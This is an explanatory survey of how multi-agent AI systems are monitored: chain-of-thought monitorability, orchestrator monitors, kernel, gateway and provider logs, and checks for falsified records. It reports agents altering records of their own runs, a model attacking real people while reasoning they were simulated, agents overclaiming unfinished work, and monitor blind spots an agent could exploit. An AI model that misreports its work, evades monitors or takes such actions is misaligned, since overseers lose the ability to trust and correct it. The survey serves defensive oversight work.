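OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, which determines how often it needs to write. The second is how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, which affects how far a monitor can trust that reasoning. Models that predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

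AISI found that recent models can do more reasoning without writing it out, and are better at leaving specified content out of the reasoning they do write. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Models still struggled to keep specified content out over tens of thousands of words. Researchers had told them to leave it out, so the test doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

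The 40-minute figure matters for agents because many harmful acts need far less thought. A deployer agent that chooses the public site over the test site makes only one decision. A Transformer doesn't need to write out steps for a decision that simple, so the monitor has to rely on the agent's habit of explaining itself.

The developers' own reports mostly agree. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the reasoning can still be revealing in serious cases. According to 凤凰网科技, some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, and their reasoning in those cases remained transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still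 considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Agents that suspect a test

Monitors are evaluated in tests, and agents increasingly notice when they might be in one. In one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching. A monitor's detection rate in such a test may not hold for the same agent in real use.

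An agent can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses automated audits in which Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5.2 had acted on it. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is.

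An agent's written reasoning about whether it is in a test can also mislead a monitor. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will use) against real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have let the attacks through, so it has to judge the action separately from the reason the agent gives.

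### What a perfect monitor of one agent would miss

Even without these difficulties, a monitor that could read, without error, everything the deployer wrote, did and represented internally could not catch the mistaken public release that follows when the planner drops "test site only". The monitor would not see the user's request. The deployer's activations would show only that it believes the user wants a public release, so the monitor would correctly conclude that the deployer is honest and is following its instructions.

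The same gap lets a planted instruction pass as a legitimate one. Suppose an outsider writes in a file that the release must go to the public site. When the coder reads the file, the coder's monitor can see that the instruction came from there. Once the coder has repeated it in a report and the planner has passed it on, the deployer's monitor sees only an order from the planner, which is entitled to give one.

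A monitor on the planner could notice that words are missing, but whether the omission causes harm depends on how the deployer acts on the shortened instruction. If the deployer used the test site by default, it would do exactly what the user wanted. The planner's monitor can't see which site the deployer chose until the deployer reports back, after the release.

The coder's monitor has a similar problem with the note the coder leaves for the tester. Suppose the note advises skipping the permission tests because they are slow. The coder's reasoning shows that it means this for quick checks while the work is in progress, but the coder leaves that out of the note. The tester follows the advice in the final check and reports that the tests passed. A bug that lets one customer download another's order history then reaches the site. Neither transcript looks wrong by itself, because the coder's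 advice seems sensible and the tester followed it. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need to see the coder's reasoning and know that the tester had used the note for the final check.

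## Inspecting the work from the orchestrator

The planner's transcript contains both the user's words "test site only" and the assignment that leaves them out, so a monitor that reads it can catch the omission. If the monitor can also block assignments, it can hold this one until the planner restores the missing words.

| What passes through the orchestrator | In the software team | What a monitor can look for |
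|---|---|---|
| Original request | The user wants the feature on the test site only | The limits that everything later has to respect |
| Plan | Write the code, test it, release it | Steps that the request does not call for, or missing ones |
| Assignments | The order to the deployer | Limits that have disappeared or changed |
| Returned results | The tester's report | Results that don't answer the assignment or that contradict each other |
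| Decisions to continue, retry or stop | A second round of testing after a failure | Endless retries, or a task closed too early |

The decisions in the last row can reveal problems that produce no error message. A developer used Yan and colleagues' diagnosis tool to compare five unfinished runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. In some, the system repeatedly searched the web for prices without making progress, but no program reported an error. In others, the orchestrator stopped searching and had an agent write a script to fetch the data.

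### Two designs that are easy to confuse

An orchestrator can check its workers' results itself, or a separate monitor can read the orchestrator's transcript.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first design in a test system with seven workers. The orchestrator alternates between planning and auditing. When auditing, it compares a worker's result with the instruction and marks the task as complete, failed, needing a retry or needing refinement. It also summarizes the result, and the planning step receives only that summary. When planning, the orchestrator is instructed to treat intermediate files and data as true and to order no extra checks unless there is a clear sign of error. This saves work, but a false report that is stated confidently shows no clear sign of error, so it would not prompt an extra check.

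*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that typical orchestration frameworks confirm only that a worker followed the agreed procedure and reached a declared end state, not that its output is correct.

Yan and colleagues' tool follows the second design, but it works only after a run has ended. It extracts the orchestrator's messages, marks where the meaning changes sharply between messages, and proposes these points as milestones for a developer to confirm. A live monitor could read the same messages and approve or block assignments.

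Both designs can draw on the same transcript, so the total variation bound limits them equally. The first design has a weakness in practice, because a planner that has dropped "test site only" will compare the deployer's report with its own shortened instruction, find that they match and mark the task complete. A separate monitor has no task of its own to finish, and the team can set it up to compare every assignment with the original request.

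### Harmful tasks divided among workers

The main argument for watching the orchestrator is that it can help catch harmful tasks that someone has split into innocent-looking parts. Suppose a user of the software team wants to steal customers' order histories. At the user's request, the planner asks the coder for a program that exports order histories, the tester to confirm that the server can send large files to an outside address, and the deployer to schedule a nightly job. Each assignment could be routine on its own, but the planner's transcript contains all three, so a monitor reading it could recognize that together they send customers' data to an outsider every night.

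Pramod and colleagues make this argument in the formal model behind their benchmark. In each worker's transcript, the orchestrator takes the place of the user. If each part of the task goes to a different worker, only the transcripts taken together imply the harmful goal. A monitor on one worker is then as limited as one that reads a conversation one message at a time. They call the orchestrator's transcript "the natural place to watch" because the orchestrator sent every part.

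They did not test this on a multi-agent system. In their benchmark, a single agent receives all the parts from one user, between three and thirteen for each harmful task. The nearest evidence is a comparison of monitors that saw different amounts of that agent's conversation. These results are for monitors that ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Detection rate, with false alarms capped at 10% | First flag between the first harmful commitment and the completed harm |
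|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| The conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |

The first two monitors judge the same thing, so the wider view is probably why misses fall from 22% to 6%. The comparison could understate or overstate the benefit of monitoring at the orchestrator layer. The agent had read all the earlier requests when it wrote each message, so one message could reveal more than a separate worker's transcript would. But the monitors with the whole conversation also saw every tool call, and an orchestrator's transcript normally doesn't include its workers' tool calls.

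The last column shows a problem with timing. Most badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A gate that flagged this early would stop some jobs before anyone had done anything wrong. On most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

The argument depends on all the parts passing through one orchestrator. If a user spreads them over several accounts or providers, each orchestrator receives only some of them.

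### How well orchestrators use workers' results

An orchestrator that checks its own workers has to understand what they send back. Zhu and colleagues measured this for more than 20 models, none newer than 2025, on 679 synthetic tasks with a checkable answer at each intermediate step. Step success is the share of those answers that came out right, and it ranged from 17% to 61%. Faithfulness is the share of the words in the previous step's key answer, c, that appear again in the orchestrator's next query, q:

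faithfulness = |words(c) ∩ words(q)| / |words(c)|

Faithfulness ranged from 58% to 70%. It measures repetition, so it can miss a complete misunderstanding. If the tester's key finding is "permission test failed" and the planner next writes "permission test passed", the planner scores two-thirds. Faithfulness also did little to separate good orchestrators from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest step success, at 61%, and 66% faithfulness, while OpenAI's o4-mini had 26% step success and 70% faithfulness.

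The models handled visible faults better. Zhu and colleagues inserted errors such as network timeouts, then compared each model's response (retrying or switching workers, for example) with a correct recovery plan. Most models scored above 75 out of 100.

Conflicting results are harder to handle because the orchestrator has to decide which worker to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this. In each task, one of four workers had a hidden risky goal, such as carrying out a planted instruction, and the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so any harmful change had to be made by a worker it had authorized.

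Orchestrators acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases where another worker's answer contradicted it, averaged over 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the program that runs the agents). In OpenCode, a coding harness, the rate ranged from 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Kimi K2.6. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four workers, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

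These figures do not measure how often orchestrators cause damage. The 72% covers only runs with an open contradiction, and the two Kimi models, which had the highest rates in OpenCode, also left the least harm there. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed reasonably well but imperfectly with human experts. Still, an orchestrator that follows risky advice after receiving a warning is a poor substitute for a gate.

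Part of the trouble came from labels in the workers' descriptions, which could show whether a worker belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When Mao and colleagues reversed these labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 75% of tasks, up from 26%. In a test of remedies with one model, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three harnesses.

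The risk spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 57% when it did so afterward. A compulsory check before any change improved most of the safety scores in two harnesses, although in one of them, OpenCode, it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. In the third harness, OpenClaw, the check made most scores worse. A safer answer reached the orchestrator there in only 20% of tasks, even when the harness had launched every worker it requested. An operator therefore has to check that results reach the orchestrator before relying on its transcript.

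### Orchestrators hidden from their workers

Some systems conceal the orchestrator from the agents it directs. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested the effects in 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as announcements of changes to team policy. In 180 runs, the agents faced escalating demands in a coercive communal home. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60.

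In Fukui's study, agents could speak publicly or write a private monologue that only the researcher saw. The study's "dissociation index" puts three measures on a common scale, then adds the share of private monologue to the count of protective words and subtracts the count of sexual words. Among groups with long ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.975 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Hidden orchestrators used 44% of their actions for monologue, compared with 11% for their workers and 22% for visible leaders. Yet every group that reviewed a faulty specification found at least one of the planted errors.

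Fukui concludes that hiding the orchestrator distorts the agents' internal states in a way that tests of their output cannot detect. The evidence for this is weak because the index records where agents wrote and which keywords they used, and Fukui did not examine the model's activations. The hidden orchestrator's instructions also told it that the other members could not see its statements directly, which by itself gave it a reason to speak less in public.

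The comparison between orchestrators and workers was exploratory, and all the main results come from one model. The perfect error detection is doubtful because the keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 reviews of clean specifications. Even if the detection was real, the index and the error counts came from different tasks, so they don't show that the same agents were disturbed and still worked well.

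The experiment does illustrate a problem for monitors on the workers. A keyword search of the workers' text, followed by a manual check, found no sign that any worker had noticed the orchestrator. The workers' transcripts contained policy announcements with no named author, so a monitor would need the orchestrator's transcript to identify who wrote them.

### Results without the work behind them

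An orchestrator usually receives a worker's report and little of the work that produced it. If a tester skips the permission tests but reports that the tests passed, the orchestrator's transcript contains the same report it would if the tester had run every test.

Such reports are often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the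 gap.

Agents covered more files when required to delegate to workers, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The best remedy is to give the monitor the worker's own records along with its report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each one with the commands and outputs that came before it. The detector scored 93% on macro-F1, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. In the tester's case, such a check would show that the permission tests never ran. But the monitor has to receive the records first. The coding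 tools that Smyth and colleagues tested keep workers' activity in separate files, which the researchers had to collect and add to the main transcript.

### An overloaded or compromised orchestrator

An orchestrator's mistakes can affect the whole task. In Zhu and colleagues' study of four systems that used GPT-4o as the orchestrator, human annotators attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. Some of these failures probably began with workers, since an orchestrator can lose track of the task while trying to recover from a worker's error.

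When long reports from the coder fill the planner's context, the program may shorten the planner's history to make room. If the shortened version omits "test site only", a monitor that reads only this version will miss the restriction too. The monitor should therefore keep its own copy of the original request and every message. A safeguard outside the orchestrator also helps, such as a deployment tool that blocks any public release the user hasn't approved.

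The planner can also be at fault, for example when it passes on the planted instruction to release to the public site. If the planner is also the monitor, it will probably approve its own order. An independent monitor can see that the instruction first appeared in the coder's report and that the user asked for the opposite. For this to work, the monitor should read the user's request from the session record. The messages should also be recorded by the surrounding program, which the planner cannot alter.

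Even an independent monitor can miss a planner's aims if the planner conceals them. For example, the planner could give the deployer an innocent-sounding version number that refers to a program the user never requested. The planner's messages would look normal, so the monitor would also need the file store's version history to discover this.

### Teams without an orchestrator

If the coder, tester and deployer agreed on the release among themselves, no single transcript would contain every assignment. Pramod and colleagues propose merging all the agents' transcripts chronologically, so each internal message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. A monitor can then read the result like a single conversation.

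The software team needs a merged record even though it has a planner, because the coder's note about the permission tests reaches the tester through the file store rather than through the planner. With that record, a monitor could read both the coder's reasoning behind the note and the tester's use of it. But the record is much longer than the planner's transcript and covers only agents the team controls.

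## Observing from outside the agents: machine, network and model provider

Even a merged record of every agent's transcript usually comes from a single source, the harness that runs the agents. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that a harness can leave things out without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and all 19 looked complete. The researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness. They also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

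A record from outside the agents can come from the machine, the network or the model provider. Suppose the planner drops the words "test site only" and the deployer then releases version 41 to the public.

| Position | What it records of the release | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The deployer's process starts the deployment program with the arguments "version 41" and "public", opens the file with the access key and connects to the deployment service | The user's request and the planner's order |
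| Network, without a gateway | An encrypted connection from the deployer's machine to the deployment service at 14:02, lasting nine seconds | The version, the destination and the reason |
| Network, with a gateway | A call to the release tool in the deployer's name, with the version and destination | The reason |
| Model provider | Requests that contain the planner's order, and a response that contains the deployer's tool call | Independent evidence that the release took place |

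The machine and network records would be the same if the user had asked for a public release. But the model provider also receives the planner's requests, which include the user's words. It could notice the missing restriction if both agents use its models and it can link their requests to the same task.

### Sensors in the operating system

To start another program, open a file or connect to the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sensor in the kernel records these calls whether or not the agent reports them. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes logging inside the agent's program. This can miss what happens after the agent runs a shell command, because the command may start programs that the logging code does not cover.

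*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel monitoring as the hardest of its architectures to bypass. But the kernel handles calls such as "open" and "connect", and can't identify actions such as sending an email or querying a database. It also has no access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning. The specification therefore rates kernel monitoring as good at enforcing unconditional prohibitions and poor at decisions that depend on context. Whether to allow a public release depends on context, since the user sometimes wants one.

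*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name, meant to recover the context by also reading the agent's conversation with its model. The tool uses eBPF, a facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs attach to the machine's encryption library and copy each request to the model just before encryption and each response just after decryption. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

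AgentSight then links the model's responses to the events that followed. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and whether a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the system call. All three would match for the release, because the deployer's model writes a command containing "version 41" and "public", and a moment later a child of the deployer's process starts with those words in its command. A second language model reads the linked events and assesses whether they fit the task.

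In one case study, an agent that was building a program followed instructions planted on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In another case, the records showed some of six coding agents waiting and retrying because they were competing for locks on the same files. The agents were affecting each other without exchanging messages, so a monitor that read only messages would have missed it.

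Zheng and colleagues report three such case studies but no accuracy rate, so it is unclear how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response.

### Linking events to the right agent

Timing and process ancestry stop working when influence passes through a file. Suppose the coder saves a script that the machine's scheduler runs an hour later. The scheduler does not descend from the coder's process, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. When a labeled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens it. In both delayed cases they tried, the labels led back to the original exchange.

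On a single machine, this method could record that the tester opened the note the coder had left in the file store. However, labels can spread until almost everything seems connected, which is likely in a workspace that every agent reads. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label at each independent prompt and recording its connection to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

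In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) worry more about blaming the wrong agent. Their system stores what the agents reported separately from what the operating system observed. It links a reported command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits within a window of at most three seconds, and it marks the link as inferred. If the coder and the tester start the same test program at nearly the same time, ExecWeave makes no link.

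This caution fails when the sensor misses the true process. ExecWeave's portable collector takes repeated snapshots of the machine, so it can miss a short process that starts and finishes between two of them. In a test with 30 processes that each lasted about 16 milliseconds, the collector caught 18 when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds and none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. Wong and Chen confirmed in a controlled test that if the true process is missing and one similar process remains, ExecWeave can link the command to the similar one. They also found that a simpler matching rule did equally well on their test cases, and they do not offer an accuracy benchmark.

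In their one run with a real multi-agent framework, all three agents ran inside the same process, so the operating system could not identify which agent had opened a file or a connection. An operator can avoid this by giving each agent its own container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 30 agent sessions this way, three at a time, and none of the 8,240 events ended up in another session's log.

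The cost of machine sensors varies widely. *Agent-Warden*, in the table below, is a system that tracks processes and files inside the kernel.

| System | Work it was tested on | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks | 1.7% to 4.5% |
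| AgentLoupe | The same three tasks | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| *Agent-Warden* (2026) | Synthetic bursts of process and file activity | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | Synthetic file and process work | 62% to 409% |

The 409% increase was small in absolute terms, because the job took only 0.09 seconds without the collector and 0.47 seconds with it. But the longest job went from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less. Agent-Warden's overhead stayed below 4%, also under heavy synthetic activity. The two workloads were not the same, but this suggests that the collection method accounts for much of the difference.

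### What machine evidence adds to detection

King and colleagues tested how much kernel records improve detection. They collected 4,047 sessions in which an agent worked on tasks with tools, some of them under attack from a tampered tool, planted text or a malicious user. For each session they kept the kernel's record and the application's record, meaning the agent's transcript and the list of tools on offer. They then trained or prompted ten detectors on each record separately and on both together. These are average AUROC values for four of the twelve kinds of attack:

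| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting misleading text in documents the agent retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the first attack, the transcript showed neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying. The third attack works entirely through text, so it left no distinctive pattern of system calls. For the fourth, neither the transcript nor the system-call record was enough on its own.

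Those detectors had seen examples of every kind of attack. On attack families left out of training, XGBoost, a standard statistical classifier, scored 0.75 with the kernel record and 0.85 with the kernel and application records together. But adding the application record did not always help. The best score on unseen families, 0.92, came from a small language model that the researchers trained on kernel records alone. Operators can't expect as much from existing security software, since the default rules of Falco, a common open-source tool for monitoring servers, scored 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

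These values probably overstate how well the records reveal harm in general. A session counted as malicious only if a check of the captured records confirmed that the attack had taken effect, so an attack that left no trace in either record could not count as a miss. The study also covers only single agents and deliberate attacks, and it judged each session after it had ended.

### Gateways and ordinary network logs

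An ordinary network log lists addresses, times and amounts of data. Nearly all traffic to model providers and outside services is encrypted, so the log doesn't show what an agent sent. It can still show that the tester, which should only run tests, has connected to an unfamiliar server, or that a very large amount of data is leaving at night.

A gateway, a service that receives the agents' tool calls and forwards them to the tools, reveals more. Because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the gateway can read and log each call, and can refuse it if the operator wants a gate there. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a paper from a major cloud provider, describes a production design in which agents connect to a single address instead of contacting each tool server directly.

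Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven MCP gateways and divides them into two types. Some give the agent a single list of every available tool, with the server's name in front of each tool's name. Others make the agent search for tools as it needs them. A monitor could learn more from the second type, because the searches show what the agent was looking for before it called a tool.

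Messages between agents can also go through a gateway. If the software team routed its assignments that way, the gateway would have a copy of the planner's order to the deployer, and the planner could not change that copy afterward. To record the coder's note to the tester, the gateway would also need to handle reads and writes in the file store.

Some tool calls never reach the network. In one standard arrangement of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's program starts the tool server as a process on the same machine and exchanges text with it directly. The July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps this arrangement and also lets developers add their own channels. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the internet, leaves out these local servers because a network scan cannot find them. A sensor on the machine would still record the tool server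 starting and the files it opened.

Other calls use the network but bypass the gateway. MCP has no step in which the agent's program checks whether a server is an approved source of tools, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, so there is no standard record of such approvals. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, advises organizations to scan their networks regularly for unauthorized servers. The results of a single scan can soon be out of date. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of 464 servers had become unreachable by the next scan about three days later, although servers inside a company may be more stable than those on the open internet.

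The NSA also recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It found that many MCP systems log nothing or only basic operating details, and it says MCP-aware security proxies are limited and still maturing.

In the strongest setup, agents can connect to the outside only through a monitored route. Dai and colleagues confined each of 84 runs to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. Even then, agents can influence one another through a service they are allowed to use. If the coder leaves a message for the tester in the file store, the network log records this as an ordinary write and an ordinary read.

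### Checking the agents' record against an outside one

An outside record can also show whether the agents' own records are complete. Zhao (2026) gives a constructed example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four, so the log is missing one.

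The signature shows that the three entries are authentic, but not that the log is complete. Zhao proves that the log alone can never confirm the firm's claim, because it would look the same if the agent had sent one more email without approval and had not recorded it.

The gateway shows that a fourth email went out, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent its own account would help identify the sender. Zhao also shows that it takes less evidence to disprove the claim that an agent sent only approved emails than to confirm it. One email that the agent definitely sent, with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals, disproves the claim. To confirm it, an auditor needs records that would have included any unapproved email.

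Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons in 28 runs where they made a harness falsify its own log, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The log had a hash chain, which reveals changes made after logging, and it passed verification in all 28 runs. Comparing the log with the outside log exposed the falsification every time.

They then altered 66 records from another set of runs, having fixed the comparison rules beforehand. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the rules flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms arose because a harness never sends a run's final tool output back to the model, so the outside log of model traffic had nothing to match it with.

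Carefully reading the record alone was a poor substitute for comparing it with the outside log. The best model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while human readers flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. But the comparison only tests whether the record is accurate, so if the deployer faithfully logs the mistaken public release, its record passes.

### How a model provider finds misuse

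The model provider keeps its own copy of the requests and responses, and its customers cannot edit that copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. An auditor who distrusts the team that runs the agents could therefore use the provider's copies to check what the model received and answered.

A provider usually starts looking for misuse by having a classifier score each exchange, and it can stop the response if the score is high enough. It can also combine the evidence for each account, so that several slightly suspicious requests together lead to a review. In the example of the user who wants to steal customers' order histories, the requests for the export program, the test of large transfers and the nightly job would all arrive under the software team's account. An analyst who put them together could recognize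 the plan without help from the planner. The provider can also look for groups of accounts with similar prompts, timing or payment details.

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find patterns across conversations without having staff read them one by one. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and is told to leave out private details. Clio then groups conversations with similar meaning, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users and arranges the rest in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

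Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also revealed that the classifiers that score single conversations had wrongly flagged some harmless ones, including questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

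Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, so it also drops a single offender whose requests resemble nobody else's. In 2025, Anthropic described a related monitor for models that operate a computer. It summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that reviewers can spot harms that are visible only across many interactions, such as a click farm. The same year, Google researchers published Urania, which produces Clio-like summaries with a mathematical limit on how much any one user's conversations can affect the result.

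Providers' threat reports include cases where each request looked harmless on its own. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. The operators had split the work into small technical tasks for Claude agents that could each pass for legitimate work in isolation. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Many of the prompts would have been unremarkable alone. The evidence was their number, repetition and focus on the same few abilities.

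Such reports cover only what providers caught, so they do not give a detection rate. They also contain little information about false alarms, which could be common when customers run agents. The software team's tester might send nearly the same prompt a thousand times a day for legitimate reasons, and this could look like a spam network to a system that checks for automated, repetitive use.

### What the provider cannot see

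A provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. If the planner runs on one company's model and the deployer on another's, neither company can compare the user's request with the deployer's action. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 describes operators who used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, so OpenAI could see only part of their activity. If the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider receives the requests. When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the requests may reach only the platform and not the company that developed the model.

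Privacy terms and storage limits further restrict what a provider can see. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to store none of their content. A provider can still score unstored requests as they arrive, but it cannot re-examine them when a new kind of misuse comes to light. With 30-day storage, the requests in a scheme spread over several months may never all be stored at the same time. Longer storage would make such schemes easier to find, but would also expose more of customers' code, business plans and personal information to leaks and misuse.

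The provider also depends on the harness to learn what happened after it sent an answer. When the deployer's model asks for a release, the provider learns the result only if the harness includes it in a later request, and only as the harness reports it. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported a failed test to the model as passed. The model traffic then contained the false result, and a language model that read the log treated it as true. A sensor on the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, which showed that the report was false in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

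## Failures that appear only between agents

A team can fail even when every agent in it behaves acceptably. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about automated controllers, which can interact to cause an accident even when every component works as designed.

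### Failures with no faulty agent

A failure arises between agents if each agent acted acceptably given what it had received, but the combined result is wrong. To check for this, a reviewer can examine each agent separately, considering only what it received and did. If the reviewer finds that an agent acted unacceptably, the failure started inside that agent, however far it spread.

The software team could release an untested version even if all four agents do their jobs. Suppose the coder saves version 41, and the planner asks the tester to check the latest version. The tester tests version 41 and reports that the latest version passes. Meanwhile, the coder rewords a label and saves version 42. The planner then tells the deployer to put the latest version on the test site, and the deployer releases version 42. The failure occurs because "the latest version" changed between the test and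 the release. The tester's log shows version 41 and the deployment tool's log shows version 42, so a monitor needs both logs to notice the problem.

Suppose instead that two tests fail, but the tester misreads the output and reports that every test passed. The planner orders the release, the deployer carries it out, and the planner tells the user that the feature works. The error started with the tester, whose transcript contains both the failed tests and the false report, so a good monitor on the tester could have stopped it there.

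Many real failures combine one agent's mistake with another agent's later choice. For example, the planner's omission of "test site only" does harm only if the deployer then picks the public site.

### Six kinds of failure between agents

The failures that recent studies describe fall roughly into six kinds. The last column lists the fewest records that would reveal each example, though finding the cause may take more.

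| Kind | Example in the software team | Smallest set of records |
|---|---|---|
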